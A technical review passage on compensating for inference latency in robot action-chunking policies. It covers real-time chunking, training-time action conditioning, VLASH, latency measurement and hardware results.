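Predicting actions in chunks can compensate for some latency because the demonstration records what the person did five steps after each image. Training on chunks therefore pairs old images with later actions, much as relabelling does. Unlike a relabelled input, an ordinary chunking policy's input leaves out the actions the robot took during the delay. The policy effectively assumes that the robot carried out the skipped start of the new chunk, when it actually carried out part of the old one.

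*Diffusion Policy* (2023), an influential imitation method that generates chunks, derives the ideal prediction for linear systems. For the integrator $s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t)$ with a gain of 0.8, it is

$$a(t+k) = -0.8 \times 0.2^k\, s(t)$$

A chunk computed at position 1 is −0.8, −0.16, −0.032 and so on. Suppose inference takes two steps, and something pushes the system from 0 to 1 just before step 0. The robot is still running the old chunk, computed at position 0, so it doesn't move at steps 0 and 1. At step 2 the position is still 1, but the robot skips the new chunk's first two actions, which were the large corrections, and starts at −0.032. The remaining actions add up to only −0.04. If each chunk runs for several steps, the next one again removes only about 4% of the distance.

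The error takes a different form if each action is a target position instead of a movement. The chunk is then 0.2, 0.04, 0.008, and the third target sends the system from 1 almost to zero in a single step. The system reaches the target, but with a larger jump than any in the log. This could help explain an early latency test in *Diffusion Policy*. In simulation, policies that output target positions kept their peak performance with up to four steps of latency, while the performance of policies that output velocities dropped more. The paper suggests that errors compound under velocity control.

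### Why switching chunks causes jumps

The old and new chunks can also take different approaches to the same task. Suppose a gripper has to pass a post, and the demonstrations go left and right equally often. The old chunk goes left and puts the gripper 3 cm left of the post's centre line at step 5. The new chunk, computed from the image at step 0, goes right and puts it 3 cm to the right at the same step. Switching chunks would require the gripper to move 6 cm in 20 ms, a speed of 3 m/s. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that such a mismatch can occur even when both chunks are valid continuations of the same past.

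Averaging the two chunks would steer the gripper into the post, even though it would make the switch smoother. Black, Galliker and Levine tried two versions of averaging on physical robots. With 100 ms of added latency, both made the arms oscillate so strongly that the robot's protective stop shut them down.

### Measuring each latency

Some of the damage comes from bad timing alone, which an engineer can fix without changing the policy. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) records demonstrations with hand-held grippers fitted with cameras. The camera's files keep images and motion in sync, so the recordings contain no latency, but on the robot the camera, arm and gripper each have their own latency.

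Chi and colleagues measured these latencies separately. For the camera, they filmed a monitor that displayed the current time as a changing QR code, then subtracted the displayed time and the monitor's own lag from the time the frame reached the computer. For the gripper, they sent wave-shaped commands and found the time shift that best matched the commands to the measured movement. From this shift, they subtracted the time the measurement took to arrive.

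The controller uses these figures in three ways. It lines up all sensor readings with the slowest stream, usually the camera, so that the policy's input describes a single moment. It discards actions whose time has passed. It sends the remaining commands early, so that the arm and gripper reach each position on time.

In the test, a robot tossed objects into bins beyond its reach and succeeded with 105 of 120. With all the latency figures set to zero, the same policy succeeded with 69. Its motion became jerky, which hardly affected grasping but disrupted the speed of the throw and the timing of the release. Chi and colleagues switched off all three corrections together, so the result can't be used to tell which one mattered most. They also added no latency beyond the hardware's own.

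### Real-time chunking: keep what is already committed

Black, Galliker and Levine propose real-time chunking (RTC), which makes the new chunk continue the old one. It works with policies that start from random numbers and refine them into a chunk over several rounds, five in the paper's experiments. In each round, RTC estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference.

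The comparison gives more weight to some actions than to others. With chunks of 50 actions, a delay of six steps and a new computation every 25 steps:

- The first 6 actions have full weight, because the robot will have carried out the old chunk's versions before the new chunk is ready.
- The next 19 have weights that fall towards zero. The old chunk has a plan for these steps, but the new image may justify changing it.
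- The last 25 have no weight, since the old chunk doesn't reach that far.

If the old chunk passes the post on the left, the new one must also begin on the left and will usually stay there. Freezing only the first six actions was less reliable, because the new chunk could still switch sides right after those six. RTC must estimate the delay before each computation, and it uses the longest of the last ten delays as a conservative estimate.

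Black, Galliker and Levine tested RTC on six two-armed tasks, including folding shirts, plugging in network cables and lighting a candle with a match. They ran the robots with their normal delay of about 6 steps and with 100 or 200 ms of added latency, which raised the delay to about 11 or 16 steps. They ran each combination of task, method and latency ten times. They mainly measured throughput, the completed share of a task divided by the time it took, so the results are not directly comparable with success rates.

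Added latency did not reduce RTC's throughput. It steadily slowed robots that paused during each computation, though they often reached a similar final score. *Homeward* likewise reports that pausing does little harm to success. RTC did achieve clearly higher final scores on two tasks, making a bed and lighting the candle, which was the only task that allowed no second attempt.

However, RTC's adjustments require extra computation, which raised the model's time per chunk from 76 to 97 ms. This adds about one step to the delay that RTC compensates for.

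### Training with the pending actions as input

Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, remove this extra computation by preparing the policy for latency during training. They draw a random delay $d$ for each training example and give the policy the demonstration's first $d$ actions as input. The policy learns to predict only the rest:

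$$p(a_{t+d},\dots,a_{t+H-1} \mid o_t,\ a_t,\dots,a_{t+d-1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation and $H$ is the length of the chunk. The input is the augmented state with an image in place of the full state, so the method is relabelled behaviour cloning that outputs a chunk. In the integrator example, a policy with this input could account for the old chunk having commanded no movement, and output −0.8 instead of −0.032.

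In Kinetix, a set of simulated physics tasks, this method solved more tasks than RTC at delays of two to four steps, with a wider gap at longer delays, but was very slightly worse at zero and one. On hardware, Black, Ren and colleagues compared the two methods on building cardboard boxes and making espresso. Training covered delays of 0 to 10 steps, or up to 200 ms. In the tests, this method had a latency of 108 ms and RTC 135 ms, with no added delay. They claim in the introduction that it performed better than RTC on these tasks, but their results support only parity in success and speed. The results are shown in a chart, and the text doesn't give exact success rates.

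### Predicting the robot's own position

A robot can predict its own position far more easily than it can predict changes in the scene. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to give the policy the robot's predicted state at the moment when the new chunk takes over. If the actions are movements, it adds the pending ones to the current position, as the Smith predictor does for the integrator. If the actions are target positions, it uses the last pending target. The policy still receives an old camera image. Both calculations assume that the arm follows its commands promptly, so the execution lag that Chi and colleagues measured would make them less accurate.

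In latency matching, Chi and colleagues make the joint readings as old as the image so that the input resembles the training data. Tang and colleagues instead change the training data, pairing each image with the robot's state and actions from a random number of steps later. The same image then appears with several states and several correct answers, which forces the policy to use the state. They found that without this training, VLAs rely too little on the robot's state to benefit from a corrected one.

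The table gives average success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The scores without delay come from a baseline that doesn't use VLASH.

| Model | Baseline, no delay | VLASH, 1 step | VLASH, 2 steps | VLASH, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.8% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 94.6% |
| SmolVLA | 79.0% | 77.1% | 78.1% | 79.1% |

The scenes in LIBERO change slowly, and the comparison doesn't include an uncorrected policy under delay, so it's unclear from these scores how much VLASH contributed. In the faster Kinetix tasks, at a delay of four steps, VLASH succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% for an uncorrected policy. However, Tang and colleagues calculated the future robot state in Kinetix by running the simulator itself forward with different random noise, which is a better predictor than any physical robot has.

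The hardware tests include two games that require fast reactions. All methods used the same vision-language-action model (VLA) and ran the robot at about twice its normal speed.

| Method | Ping-pong balls returned | Whack-a-mole hits per round |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing during inference | 0 of 20 | 3.2 |
| Switching chunks without correction | 0 of 20 | 8.6 |
| RTC | 0 of 20 | 11.0 |
| VLASH | 11 of 20 | 28.8 |

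The large lead over RTC has at least two possible causes. VLASH corrects the robot's state, and it also computes faster, at 29 ms compared with 50 ms for RTC in a separate measurement on the same type of graphics processor. Training-time action conditioning would have been a more informative comparison because it avoids RTC's extra computation. VLASH also had the highest success rates on picking, stacking and sorting cubes, with a delay of two steps at 30 commands per second. These games and tasks used only the system's own latency.

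### What needs retraining

| Method | Training needed | Cost on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Latency matching | None, but someone has to measure each latency | Discarded actions |
| RTC | None | About 21 ms more per chunk |
| Training-time action conditioning | Fine-tuning with random delays | No extra computation |
| VLASH | Fine-tuning with shifted states and actions | No extra computation |

These methods require fine-tuning, but developers usually fine-tune a VLA for each new task anyway. Black, Ren and colleagues added their method during 8,000 training updates, starting from a model that had never received pending actions as input. With VLASH, the policy learns more slowly per update. After 10,000 updates it scored 87.1% on LIBERO without delay, compared with 94.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, but after 30,000 the scores were 96.6% and 96.8%. VLASH processes each image once for several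 shifted states, which reduced the time for 30,000 updates from about three and a half hours to one. Both methods need only the original demonstrations, so an engineer can apply them to a log recorded without delay.

Making the policy faster also helps. *FlashVLA* (2026) generates chunks faster and lets each chunk depend only on itself and earlier ones, which keeps consecutive chunks consistent. On 50 simulated two-armed tasks with a one-step delay, which is a mild test, it succeeded 90.6% of the time, compared with 86.9% for VLASH and 86.0% for a standard VLA without delay.

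### Does the demonstrator give away the answer?

As with other relabelled data, the logged actions can reveal what the demonstrator saw during the delay. If a ball rolls left during the delay, the demonstrator's hand soon follows it, so the pending actions given to training-time action conditioning reveal where the ball went. So does the robot position given to VLASH. When the policy runs on the robot, both inputs come from its own earlier chunk, which contains no information about where the ball went.

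Human reaction time should limit this bias. People need roughly 200 ms to respond to something unexpected, so a demonstrator's movements in the first 200 ms after an image contain almost no response to surprises that occur after it. The demonstrator was also acting on old information, so a latency of 100 ms may put an imitator at little disadvantage compared with the person it copies. Reaction time doesn't limit the bias for later actions in a chunk, or for policies trained on Kinetix, where the demonstrators were programs that reacted immediately.

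### An outside event during the delay

No chunking method can respond to an event until the network has processed an image of it. Tang and colleagues calculate the worst case, in which something happens just after the camera takes a picture. If the robot starts a new computation as soon as the last one ends, it must finish the current computation and run another before it can respond, which takes 200 ms at 100 ms per computation. A robot that pauses to compute and then carries out 25 actions takes 700 ms to respond.

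RTC's hardware tests were closer to the slow end of this range. The robot started a new computation only after 25 steps, so it could take about 31 steps (620 ms) to respond at its normal latency and 820 ms with the longest added delay. RTC's steady throughput therefore applies to tasks such as folding and tidying, where objects mostly stay still. Black, Galliker and Levine acknowledge that they did not test more dynamic tasks, such as walking, on hardware.

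VLASH's corrected robot state doesn't solve this problem, because the image is still old. *EagleVLA* (2026) argues that the future robot state alone becomes less useful as latency grows, and trains an extra module to predict a compact representation of the future scene. *FutureRTC* (2026) adds a module that predicts both the robot's state and its observations at the time of execution. These modules are similar to the belief model. They can help with a ball already in flight if the input reveals its speed, but they can't predict that someone will move a cup after the camera takes its picture. Any delayed policy will lose some performance to changes like this.

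*DREAM-Chunk* (2026) prepares several chunks and uses a learned model to match their predicted outcomes to the camera images. In a task with a moving object, it failed four times, while a robot that ran its chunks without checking failed eight times. Preparing five chunks instead of one gave the robot more alternatives but raised inference time from 129 to 304 ms, so those alternatives were based on older information.

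### Reinforcement learning on physical robots

A small network can respond to fresh images while the large one is still computing. Dong and colleagues use this in Real-Time EXPO-FT, where the VLA proposes several chunks from an old image, taking the pending actions into account. When the robot needs the next chunk, a small network adjusts each proposal using the latest image, and a critic picks the chunk with the highest Q-value from the originals and the adjusted versions. Each adjustment has a fixed maximum size, so the robot stays close to the VLA's behaviour. The robot still carries out the chosen chunk without further correction, but the first action now draws on the current image instead of one $d$ steps old.

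The tests covered passing objects between robots, balancing a ball, kicking in table soccer and picking up moving objects. With at most 10 minutes of practice on the robot, average success rose from 42% to 97%. These are the strongest hardware results for a learned critic under inference latency, but the policy trains online after starting from demonstrations.

Ten minutes of practice was enough for small tabletop tasks with a pretrained policy. This weakens one argument for learning offline, made by Zhan and colleagues, that collecting data with realistic delays is infeasible. The argument is more convincing for drones, cars and other machines that a bad policy could destroy.

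A critic trained on static data may overestimate the returns a delayed robot can achieve. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026), which studies a related method, proves that data from delayed policies can be enough to learn the Q-values of the best undelayed chunking policy, provided the data cover that policy's actions. A delayed robot can't carry out that policy, so it may be unable to reach the returns those Q-values describe.

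No published study appears to have tested offline reinforcement learning on a physical robot with added latency. A first experiment could train a policy on a fixed log with rewards, then run it on a robot with the added delays of 100 and 200 ms that Black, Galliker and Levine used.
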